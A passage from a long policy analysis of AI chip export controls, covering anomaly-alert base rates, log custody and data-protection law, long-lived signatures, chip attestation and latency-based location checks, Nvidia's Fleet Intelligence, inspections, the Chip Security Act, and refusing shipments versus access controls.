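Reconciliation can't catch a restricted company that uses a valid account, because the log accounts for all the chip-hours the company uses. An operator might look for such users with software that scores every session for warning signs, such as an unexpected location, a new device or unusual hours. This is roughly what Guccione's real-time monitoring would do.

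Suppose a site has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 belong to forbidden users. The software detects 95% of these sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which is better than most real systems would do.

True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is real. At 15 minutes each, checking them all takes about 250 hours, or more than six weeks of one person's time. After checking several hundred false alerts caused by engineers on business trips, the reviewer is likely to start dismissing alerts as quickly as overworked approvers accept requests.

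The number of alerts is also weak evidence of whether diversion is happening. A site with no forbidden users would get about 1,000 alerts, nearly as many as the site with 10 bad sessions. An operator that tells BIS it investigated 1,000 suspicious sessions has therefore shown little more than that it runs the software.

Requiring two warning signs would greatly reduce false alerts if the signs were independent. With the same error rates for each, the site would get about 1 false alert and 9 true ones. But warning signs tend to occur together. An engineer who flies to Frankfurt and borrows a laptop sets off both the location check and the device check for the same innocent reason.

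It would probably be better to review customers instead of sessions. A restricted company training a model logs in many times through the same few accounts, so its sessions can be judged together. If the site has 500 customers and one is a front, a test with the same error rates would produce 0.95 true alerts and 0.5 false ones on average. No one has shown that a test for customers can be that accurate, but even a much less accurate one would produce a list short enough for a compliance officer to work through. The test would combine the commercial signs described earlier, such as payments from an unfamiliar third party, with log evidence of how the company uses its chips.

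The 95% figure is also too high for the cases that matter most. When an operator has helped a restricted company set up its accounts, the sessions come from expected devices at expected times, because the operator chose those devices and times. If the software caught 5% of these sessions, it would produce about one true alert for every 2,000 false ones.

### Who should hold the logs

Guccione wants organizations to retain access logs and session records "for regulatory review", without specifying who should store them. The simplest arrangement is for the operator to keep the entries and an outsider to keep the signed roots. The outsider learns almost nothing about customers, because each root is only 32 bytes and reveals no names or numbers.

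The operator can still lose the entries, by accident or on purpose. The outsider could then prove that the log had 1,048,576 entries on March 14, but not what was in them. BIS would need a rule that penalizes operators for losing logs. It could model this on the November rule, which presumes that a seller knows of a forbidden use when the data center will not supply enough information. BIS could extend the same presumption to operators whose logs do not match their roots.

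Alternatively, an independent custodian could hold a full encrypted copy of the log. The operator could divide the decryption key into three shares, for itself, the custodian and an auditor, so that any two of them could open it. No party could then read the log alone, and the auditor and custodian could open it even if the operator refused to cooperate.

The custodian's location would affect how easily BIS could get the logs. BIS can issue a subpoena to a company in the United States and ask a court to enforce it. Part 762 requires a company abroad to produce the records, but BIS can't easily compel it and would have to rely on threats to future shipments. Foreign customers may therefore object to an American custodian, and BIS may not want to rely on a custodian in the country where it suspects diversion.

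A custodian serving many operators would also have detailed information about which companies are training models, where, and at what scale, which foreign intelligence services would want. Guccione's warning about "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks applies here, since a thief could copy the encrypted logs today and wait for a way to read them. The custodian would need quantum-resistant encryption and would be safer storing as little data as possible.

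### Confidentiality and data-protection law

Even a log that contains no code or data can reveal trade secrets. A competitor who saw that an AI company had reserved 3,000 chips from January to April could guess that it was training a new model and roughly when the training would finish. Merkle proofs let the operator disclose one customer's entries without the others. The operator should also add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could guess what a neighboring entry contains and check the guess against the hash in the proof.

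But a proof that one entry is in the log does not rule out others like it. To confirm that restricted companies had less than 12 million TPP in total, an auditor has to check every entry. The practical compromise is probably for an audit firm to see the whole log under a confidentiality agreement and report only a result, such as the highest TPP that restricted companies had in each month. This would require customers to trust the firm with their secrets and BIS to trust its calculations.

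The entries about people raise other legal problems. Names, and usually the network addresses of individual engineers, are personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A company in Frankfurt can keep such data to meet a legal obligation only if the obligation comes from EU or national law, so it could not rely on the EAR for this. It would have to argue that its legitimate interest in keeping the data outweighs the engineers' privacy. Under Article 48, a foreign agency's order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad unless a treaty supports it, although other legal grounds may be available. Singapore and Malaysia, where many of the chips in question are, also restrict transfers of personal data abroad.

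Much of this conflict is avoidable because BIS's limits apply to companies, so an auditor can calculate a customer's TPP from its ultimate parent, its chips and its dates without knowing which engineer logged in. The operator could keep engineers' names and addresses in a separate file in their own country and identify them only by a code in the main log. BIS would need the separate file only when investigating a particular customer, and could then ask the local government for help.

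Deletion takes more planning because people may have a right to erase their data, and a Merkle tree is designed to expose missing entries. The operator can encrypt each person's details under a separate key, log the encrypted version, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. The hashes still match, but nobody can read the details. A strict regulator might still treat the remaining encrypted record as personal data.

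Access logs are harder to obtain from China, whose Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law forbid companies to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement agencies without the Chinese government's approval. The Data Security Law covers business data as well as personal data, so it would still apply if names were replaced with codes. If BIS required a Shanghai buyer of H200s to hand over its access logs as a license condition, the Chinese government would decide whether the buyer could comply. BIS could deny the next license over a refusal, but the buyer would already have the chips.

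### Signatures that have to last until 2035

The log in the earlier example has to remain convincing until December 2035, but its signatures may not stay secure that long. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and did not name the affected algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics.

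US agencies assessed the findings with the companies and also saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) However, the agencies expect AI with such abilities to spread, including to criminals and hostile governments. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to make their own move to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

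If a signature can be forged, the harm depends on whose it is. The operator has its own signing key and can sign any root at any time, so it has no need to forge its own signature. But if others can forge that signature, the operator can disown an inconvenient root from 2027 by suggesting that the outsider made it up. The operator would gain more by forging the outsider's signature. If the outsider signs and dates a receipt for each root, the operator could rewrite the 2027 log and forge a matching receipt.

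An outsider that keeps the roots in its own archive is safe against the second trick. If BIS has had a root on file since March 2027, it can verify what the log contained then, whatever happens to the signatures. The signatures matter when BIS has to convince someone else, such as a court. One remedy is to give copies of the roots to several parties who are unlikely to conspire, and another is to publish them. In 1995 the company Surety began printing weekly hash values in the notices section of The New York Times, so anyone who wanted to backdate a document would have had to alter every library's copy of the newspaper.

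The hashes are probably safer than the signatures. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards, relies entirely on hash functions and can use SHA-256. If the new findings leave SLH-DSA intact, they presumably do not include a general break of SHA-256. They could still include a more limited attack that finds two log entries with the same hash, which a dishonest operator could use to cheat because it writes its own entries. SLH-DSA was designed to withstand that kind of attack on its hash function, so an intact SLH-DSA is weaker evidence that no such attack exists.

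Post-quantum signatures are not a complete answer either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, though no production system was using HAWK. On November 30, Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two US post-quantum standards. Experts consider this attack far short of a break, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, and the weaknesses in the December 5 statement are unrelated to it.

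An operator can sign each root with two schemes that rely on different mathematics, so that a forger has to break both. SLH-DSA is a good choice for one of them because its main drawback, large signatures, hardly matters here. Its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes, so signing a root every hour for five years would produce about 344 megabytes of signatures.

The operator can also renew old signatures. Before a signature scheme becomes unsafe, the operator hashes the old roots and their signatures together and has the outsider sign and date the result under a newer scheme. Once forgers can break the old scheme, a new signature proves only that the old records existed on the day of renewal, and some might already be fake. Since nobody outside a small group knows which algorithms the December findings affect, an operator with logs signed under older schemes has good reason to renew those signatures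 soon.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to help with the wider change. They were among the eight companies behind Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which backs a faster move to the NIST standards. The eight did not include the smaller Southeast Asian operators that feature in the diversion cases.

The National Security Agency wants owners of the US government's most sensitive networks to be able to change cryptographic algorithms quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this ability as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. The agency also asked those owners to list everything that depends on digital signatures, and warned that firmware signatures and keys built into hardware can be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. Its advice does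 not bind commercial data centers, but an operator choosing log-signing equipment in 2027 would face the same problem. A signing device that supports only one algorithm might need replacing several times before the first records expire.

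## Checking an operator that cannot be trusted

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody has changed a record since the operator wrote it, but not that the record was accurate in the first place. The operator also decides who gets an account, which administrators the PAM system accepts and which servers send logs. These controls help an operator that wants to keep restricted companies out, but one that wants to let them in can enroll a Chinese company under another name, approve its own requests, or run some of its servers on a second network with no logging.

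The operator would have a good reason to do so, since 758 H100s would bring in about $13 million a year at the price assumed earlier. Stricter controls would not remove the problem, because the operator would run those too. The annual audits that Guccione wants would catch a complicit operator only if the auditor could compare the operator's records with evidence the operator does not control. Such evidence can come from the chip, the time a signal takes to reach it, site visits, and records that others keep, such as customs declarations and power bills.

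### How a chip attests to its identity

An AI chip can hold a secret key that its owner cannot read. The chip uses this key for attestation, which works in four steps:

1. During manufacture, the maker gives the chip a unique secret key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. A verifier outside the data center sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
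3. The chip hashes its own firmware and settings, adds the challenge, and signs the resulting report with its key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the challenge is its own, and compares the hashes with reference values for the maker's approved firmware.

The challenge stops the operator from recording a good report in January and sending it again in June.

Nvidia describes a service of this kind in its introduction to Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring tool. Software on the server collects the chip's signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with reference values that it produces along with the firmware. The check runs daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail.

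The operator cannot forge a passing result by editing a database, because it has neither the chip's key nor control of Nvidia's service. The replica servers in the Super Micro case would have failed the check, even with serial-number stickers moved using a hair dryer, because they had no working chips to sign a report.

A pass shows that a particular genuine chip was running approved firmware at the time of the check. It does not show who was using the chip, who owned that customer or what the customer was computing. In the earlier example of three customers secretly owned by one Chinese company, all 800 chips could pass the check every day.

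An attacker who extracted a chip's key could use any computer to answer challenges meant for that chip. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), says the key is on the chip and is very small and difficult to remove. Because each chip has its own key, a smuggler with 758 chips would need to extract 758 keys. A flaw that let software read the keys would be much more serious, since the smuggler could use it on every chip.

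Older chips are a more immediate gap. Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations, and not on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, which account for much of the documented smuggling. Hopper hardware may be capable of it, since Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of attestation-based location checks with H100s. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the company was looking at options for older generations, according to TechRound.

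### Locating a chip by its reply time

Attestation establishes which chip is answering, and the time it takes to answer limits how far away it can be. The verifier sends the challenge from a landmark, a trusted server at a known location, and measures the time until the signed reply arrives. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and it has to go there and back:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

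A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers of the landmark.

If a chip that is meant to be in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, answers a landmark in Singapore in 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 kilometers of that landmark. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal would need almost 20 milliseconds to travel there and back through fiber. The owner cannot make a chip in China answer in 2 milliseconds by changing the server's software.

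The owner can delay the reply, but this makes the chip look farther away than it is. According to AI Frontiers, a very slow reply leaves a very large area of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, which regulators could treat as a sign of tampering.

Radio signals travel faster than signals in fiber, at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a smuggler with a chain of microwave towers could make a chip look closer than it is. A careful verifier would use the radio speed. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore then means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, which still rules out Hainan.

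The measured delay also includes the time the chip spends signing. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 kilometers to the limit unless the verifier subtracts it, and subtracting it is safe only if the owner cannot make the chip sign faster than expected.

Real cables take detours, which makes chips look farther away. Using several landmarks helps, because the chip must lie in the area where all of their circles overlap. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and a regulator could rent servers from cloud companies to use as landmarks. GPS would be a worse choice because people can fake its signals, and the real signals often do not get through a data center's walls.

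Estimates of the method's accuracy differ. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory checks, puts it at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles at best. Either is enough to tell Johor from Shenzhen. The method is weaker near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a landmark there would not show which country the chip is in.

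Location checks do nothing about rental, because rented chips stay where the paperwork says they are.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this would limit its use against smugglers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 data center chips. That is fewer than the 136,000 processors Megaspeed alone reportedly imported.

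The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends the chips' load, power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia. Nvidia has published the agent's code, so customers can check what it collects. The agent cannot change any settings, so it cannot stop a forbidden job.

An operator with full rights over its servers can remove the agent or never install it on some of them, and Nvidia would notice only by checking its shipment records. The operator might also be able to falsify the load figures, since Nvidia says the chip signs the integrity measurements but does not say it signs the load figures. False load figures would help the operator hide the missing chip-hours that an auditor would look for.

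The requirement also leaves out buyers that do not call themselves cloud companies. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use.

Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses, according to Voltgrid News. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalties either. Nvidia's obvious sanction would be to refuse further sales, which matters to an operator that wants to grow. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if that helped get its customers approved (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

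### Chips that go silent or never report

A boxed chip has no power, so it cannot answer a challenge or write a log entry. This is a serious limitation, because smugglers mostly seem to divert chips before anyone installs them. Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse.

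A seller can still learn from missing reports if it knows when to expect the first one. It could require every chip to attest within, say, 60 days of delivery and hold back the next shipment if many do not. With such a deadline, and chips able to attest, the missing reports from Company-1 would have been obvious after its first few orders. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary would also have had to explain its unopened boxes. Honest buyers sometimes wait months for power or cooling, so the seller would have to grant extensions and check the reasons for them.

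Chips that have been reporting also go silent for ordinary reasons, such as repairs and network faults. If 1% of the 100,000 chips in Fleet Intelligence are offline on a given day, that is 1,000 chips, too many to visit. It would make more sense to look for groups that go silent together. One server that is silent for a week is probably broken, but if 95 servers disappear from the same site and stay silent for two weeks, the operator may have sold them.

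Under Nvidia's scheme as announced, a chip that has reached Shenzhen can stay offline, report nothing and keep training models. Enforcement then depends on someone investigating and on the buyer having something to lose. A cloud company that needs new chips every year has something to lose, unlike a shell company that plans to close after one shipment.

Some legitimate data centers also keep their machines off the internet for security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits for these.

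### On-site inspections

An inspector can count boxed and disconnected chips, but only if the operator lets her in and has not prepared the site. Company-1, for example, allegedly staged thousands of replicas. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that the company's general counsel had put Megaspeed on the no-sale list after some shipment inspections were blocked.

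At the same hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers had moved computers with Nvidia chips into China, though he said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had done so. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer.

Attestation would make inspections harder to fool. The inspector could choose servers at random, have the staff switch them on, and send each chip a challenge from her own computer. If a site had 2,107 servers, the number that Super Micro's compliance team recorded, and a quarter were replicas, a sample of 20 would miss all the replicas only about 0.3% of the time. If only 21 were replicas, the same sample would miss them all about 82% of the time, and the inspector would have to test about 280 servers for a 95% chance of finding one.

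An inspection visit shows only what was there that day. An operator that knows the date can prepare for it, so short notice probably matters as much as sample size. Foreign governments also have to allow American inspectors in, which makes surprise visits difficult.

Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and recommends them for high-risk exports. Video inspections, in which an auditor tells staff where to point the camera, cost less but are easier to stage, and an operator could use AI to generate the video. Avellar suggests using timing checks first, then a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong.

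Nvidia says it will keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It knows its products better than BIS does, and it has the shipping records. But it profits from the sales, and its senior staff may have ties to customers. Huang told the senators that he had not informed Nvidia's board or the government of his relationship with Alice Huang, a top Megaspeed executive.

BIS has no such stake in the sales, but its capacity is limited. Avellar describes BIS's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar says would not completely close the gap.

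### Accredited outside auditors

Private auditors with the right access could do checks that an operator cannot be trusted to do on itself, such as comparing the chips on site with the supplier's records or tracing the owners of the largest customers from scratch. As of July 2026, BIS had no system for accrediting such auditors, according to Avellar. IAPS has proposed one.

Outside oversight already exists at a few sites under individual agreements. *Verifying the Stack* (2026), by the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal, describes two. One is at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, where the verification system for the Shaheen III supercomputer follows the conditions of its BIS export license. The other is a controlled computing environment at G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The consulting firm proposes making outside oversight a permanent part of the rules for exporting AI systems.

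The paper discloses its authors' interest in outside oversight. Their group is the Commerce Department's approved outside security consultant for the KAUST project, and it helped design the environment at G42 while at another firm. A rule requiring outside overseers would create work for them, just as a PAM requirement would for Guccione's company.

The paper first cites as evidence that KAUST's machine is the fastest in the Middle East and met its deadlines, and that G42 has produced good models. This supports the paper's claim that verification need not slow a project down. It is weak evidence of whether the overseers would catch a cheating operator, and these two operators had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. The paper acknowledges that both projects benefited from head-of-state support, years of planning and individually negotiated licenses, and that future projects probably will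 not.

An auditor's independence also depends on who chooses and pays it. If operators do, an auditor that reports too many problems will lose clients to a more lenient competitor. BIS could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself, collecting the fees and sending its own staff to recheck a few sites each year. Alvarez & Marsal leaves questions of accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability open.

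### Customs records, power use and informants

The countries where the chips are installed have their own reasons to know who buys them. A recent Bloomberg investigation found Nvidia Blackwell hardware at a data center in Shanghai, and Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to the Malaysian technology site Lowyat.NET in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. His request would not oblige data centers to report anything.

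A government could also require importers to declare their AI chips and require data centers to declare their power use, then compare the two. If a company imports 10,000 H100s and says it runs them, its 1,250 servers should draw up to about 12.8 megawatts before cooling, so a site that draws 2 megawatts is not running them all.

Electricity use would be a useful test of the Megaspeed figures. If the roughly 50,000 processors that Nvidia could not account for were H100s running at full load, they would need about 64 megawatts. A power company would know whether it was supplying that much. Low electricity use would not prove that the chips had left the country, since they might be in storage, but it would give inspectors a reason to visit.

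Power records come from the utility's own meter, and they cover chips that never send a report to Nvidia. But they do not identify users, so a fully rented data center looks the same in them whether its customers are Malaysian or Chinese. The government would also need to be willing to investigate, and countries that compete for data center investment may not do so thoroughly.

The best independent evidence that an operator is renting chips to a restricted company may come from its employees. An accountant, for example, could see payments from an undisclosed Chinese company, which a chip cannot detect. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that BIS collects because of their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* on the Indian news site Mangalorean.com. For a penalty the size of Applied Materials'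 $252 million, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill then went to the House.

The reward depends on BIS collecting a fine, which is realistic against a large company with American business but much less so against a shell company in Southeast Asia. The bill would ban employers from retaliating, but an employee in Malaysia may struggle to enforce that protection.

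### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some of these checks mandatory. The original bill, from May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips, as TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* reported. Later versions are more flexible. The text that one of its sponsors, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered for the defense bill on June 28, 2026, requires a "chip security mechanism". This must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". In Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the mechanisms include:

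- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic attestations, here meaning statements by an American company, its subsidiary or another entity that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- timing checks from a trusted landmark server.

This choice probably explains why press reports have disagreed about whether the act requires location tracking. The act requires some way to verify that chips have not gone to the wrong country, and tracking by signal is one option.

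The second option relies on a company's own statements rather than on signed reports produced by a chip. The text allows such statements only from companies that keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This condition suits a large American cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad. The operator is still vouching for itself, although a company with most of its business in the United States has more to lose by lying than Company-1 did.

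The department would have to meet these deadlines:

| Time after the act becomes law | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and begin requiring the mechanisms |
| 2 years, then yearly for 3 more | Study whether to require stronger mechanisms |

Commerce could vary the requirements by region and company and keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current end user. The register would be the most useful part for BIS, which has no such list now. Commerce could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or guarding the chips.

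A failed check would have mild consequences. The final rule "may", but need not, require companies to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, and to report signs of tampering. The text does not provide for turning chips off. The main requirement also applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips that stay where they are.

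The act would do little about remote users. Its first study must consider chips that someone has illegally "accessed", but the requirement concerns diversion to a country. A restricted company renting chips in Malaysia would pass any of the three checks.

According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), the Senate's defense bill contained the act in November 2026, and the Trump administration had by then commented on the act and two related bills without endorsing them. Eastland reports that in early December negotiators approved the three bills for the final defense package with few changes. The negotiators had not released the final text, so its details may differ from the June version. Both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

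### Objections to the act

Nvidia mainly objects that tracking or disabling features would weaken its chips' security. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the June text, which provides only that the section does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. The text also preserves the department's other powers, so it would not stop BIS from trying to require a kill switch under a different law.

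The supporters have a better case on timing checks. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that such a check would not reveal what the customer is doing, or even exactly where the chip is. Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, thinks the necessary update would not be much work. Any firmware update can introduce a flaw, but an attacker could do far less damage with a function that only signs a challenge than with one that can turn a chip off.

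An industry group that includes Nvidia had also argued that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible, Eastland reports. This argument became much weaker when Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which it promoted as a new technology after Huang's hearing. But Tech Times, as relayed by Voltgrid News, warned that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, and there is little public evidence from tests in which someone seriously tried to do this.

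Honest customers would also bear some of the burden. Rudometkin said that his company's vetted Malaysian customers already face a new layer of compliance from the November rule, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". Foreign buyers might turn to Huawei if American chips came with more conditions. Commerce could waive the act's requirements only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other powers could not deal with foreign competition. The department would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

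The act might also make some sales easier. The first report to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that carry the mechanisms. A country that the United States now considers risky could then receive chips it would otherwise be refused.

BIS may lack the staff to use the information. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which covers the version a House committee approved in March, estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the rules, process licenses, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare the reports to Congress. If 1,000 chips stopped reporting on an ordinary day, those 10 people would have to rely on Nvidia and the operators to explain most of the cases.

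## How access controls compare with refusing to ship

BIS can avoid most of the work of checking an operator by denying it the chips. Nobody then has to trace its customers, read its logs or find out why 95 of its servers stopped responding. But this also denies chips to honest customers, and it does not stop a smuggler from ordering in another buyer's name.

### Six routes against four measures

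In the table below, "prevents" means a measure can keep computing power from the banned user, and "detects" means it leaves evidence someone could act on later. Refusing to ship means denying chips to restricted companies and to other buyers or countries that BIS distrusts. Independent checks include signed reports from the chips, timing checks, inspections, outside audits, and customs or power records.

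| Route | Refusing to ship | Identity and ownership checks | Administrator controls with logs | Independent checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diversion in shipment | Does nothing if the smuggler names a buyer that BIS accepts | Prevents it if the seller discovers that the buyer is a front | Does nothing, because the chips are still in boxes | Detects chips that never report and replicas that cannot answer |
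| Removal after installation | Prevents it at operators that BIS has refused | Does nothing, because the customers are the same | Detects servers that stop sending log entries | Detects chips that go silent or answer from too far away |
| Rental by a restricted company | Prevents it at refused data centers, but not where chips are already running | Prevents it if the search reaches the ultimate parent | Detects use above the threshold if the recorded owner is right | Detects it if an auditor traces the owners |
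| Credential compromise | Prevents it only by leaving the site without chips | Prevents most phishing | Detects odd sessions, and quotas limit the loss | Does nothing, because the chips stay in place and pass their checks |
| Insider misuse | Prevents it only by leaving the site without chips | Does nothing, because the login is genuine | Prevents it if the approver checks the request | Detects power use or chip-hours that nobody paid for |
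| Operator complicity | Prevents it if BIS suspects the operator in time | Does nothing, because the operator runs the checks | Does nothing, because the operator approves its own requests | Detects it, because the evidence comes from elsewhere |

Administrator controls help the most against compromised credentials and insider misuse, the routes with the least evidence of diversion. They do nothing to stop diversion in shipment, which accounts for most of the prosecutions. Only refusing to ship or an outside check helps against a complicit operator, and BIS may need the outside check to know which operators to refuse.

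### The case for refusing

Refusing to ship chips doesn't depend on the buyer's cooperation, an administrator who could be bribed, or firmware that needs patching. Access controls need constant upkeep, an operator that wants them to work, and a court or agency that can punish the operator if it doesn't enforce them.

Those conditions are hardest to meet in China. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the access conditions on H200 licenses difficult to audit there because buyers can move chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and the line between civilian and military firms is blurred.

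Refusing to ship can also withhold a lot of computing power, even if smugglers get around part of the refusal. The institute cites an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese companies buy nearly 1 million H200s. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s. Licensed sales could therefore have supplied more computing power than all smuggling up to then. Refusing those sales would not have kept out all of the H200s, because some buyers would have turned to the gray market.

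Refusing exports now would not affect chips that have already shipped, such as the 136,000 processors that Megaspeed reportedly imported, or the rental contracts on chips in Malaysian data centers. BIS needs some way to control how those chips are used.

The threat of refusing further shipments is also the main incentive to comply with the access controls, so an operator that expects to get no more chips anyway has much less reason to keep good logs.

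### Renting out chips instead of shipping them

Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that a chip exporter can choose the first destination but has almost no say over who uses the chips later, what for, or for how long. They therefore preferred supervised cloud rentals to a ban on Chinese customers. They thought a ban would reduce American providers' market share and encourage China to build its own capacity.

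Heim and Egan also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on how much computing power American cloud companies rented to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese rentals could then show that customers were splitting up their work, without anyone reading individual logs.

Part of their comparison is out of date. Nvidia can now check the location of its newest chips, and BIS claims authority over changes in how chips are used after delivery. Their argument about rentals still holds for an American cloud company, which owns the chips and answers to American courts. It is much weaker for an operator like Megaspeed, because the company BIS would rely on to cut off the customer is the one it suspects.

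*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 paper from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, also favors more attention to rentals. It recommends that cloud providers verify their customers as banks do and monitor high-risk AI work. Monitoring goes further than identity checks, because a provider would have to learn something about what customers compute.

The Institute for Security and Technology expects some companies to respond to rental restrictions by trying to get the hardware, which could increase smuggling, and others to move to providers outside the United States. Conversely, if China could buy plenty of H200s, its companies would have less reason to rent.

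Some members of the institute's working group also thought that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth of the job's size. A tenth of BIS's threshold would be 1.2 million TPP, or 76 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, 76 chips cost about $109,000 a month, which many startups and university groups can afford. Most customers checked at that level would have no connection to China.

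### Exports tied to security features

Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress would make export limits depend on how secure the chip is. When he wrote *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (rebuilding.tech, 2025), the AI Diffusion Rule let a company in most countries receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license. Burga proposed cutting this to about 200 in countries where he saw a high risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore, but keeping the 1,700 limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate from BIS.

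To earn the certificate, the manufacturer would have to show that the chip could reveal a move to a banned country or would lose much of its usefulness there, and that defeating these features would be expensive. The manufacturer, not BIS, would pay for the testing. Burga wanted BIS to state the security goals and let companies find ways to meet them, so that a chip maker with a better design could sell more chips.

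The lower limit alone would have been a modest obstacle. Burga noted that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. Getting 1,700 chips under a limit of 200 would take nine companies instead of one, which might add a few tens of thousands of dollars to an order that Burga valued at $42.5 million. The extra companies would also mean more paperwork and more chances for someone to notice a shared address.

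Burga argued that his plan carried little risk because it tightened the rules for ordinary chips and left them unchanged for certified ones. If smugglers defeated the security features, the United States would be no worse off than before. His argument no longer holds, because in November 2026 BIS abolished the exception he wanted to amend and began requiring licenses for the countries that worried him most. Exempting certified chips now would loosen the rules, so BIS would have to be confident that the security features work. It could instead keep the license requirement and review applications for certified chips faster.

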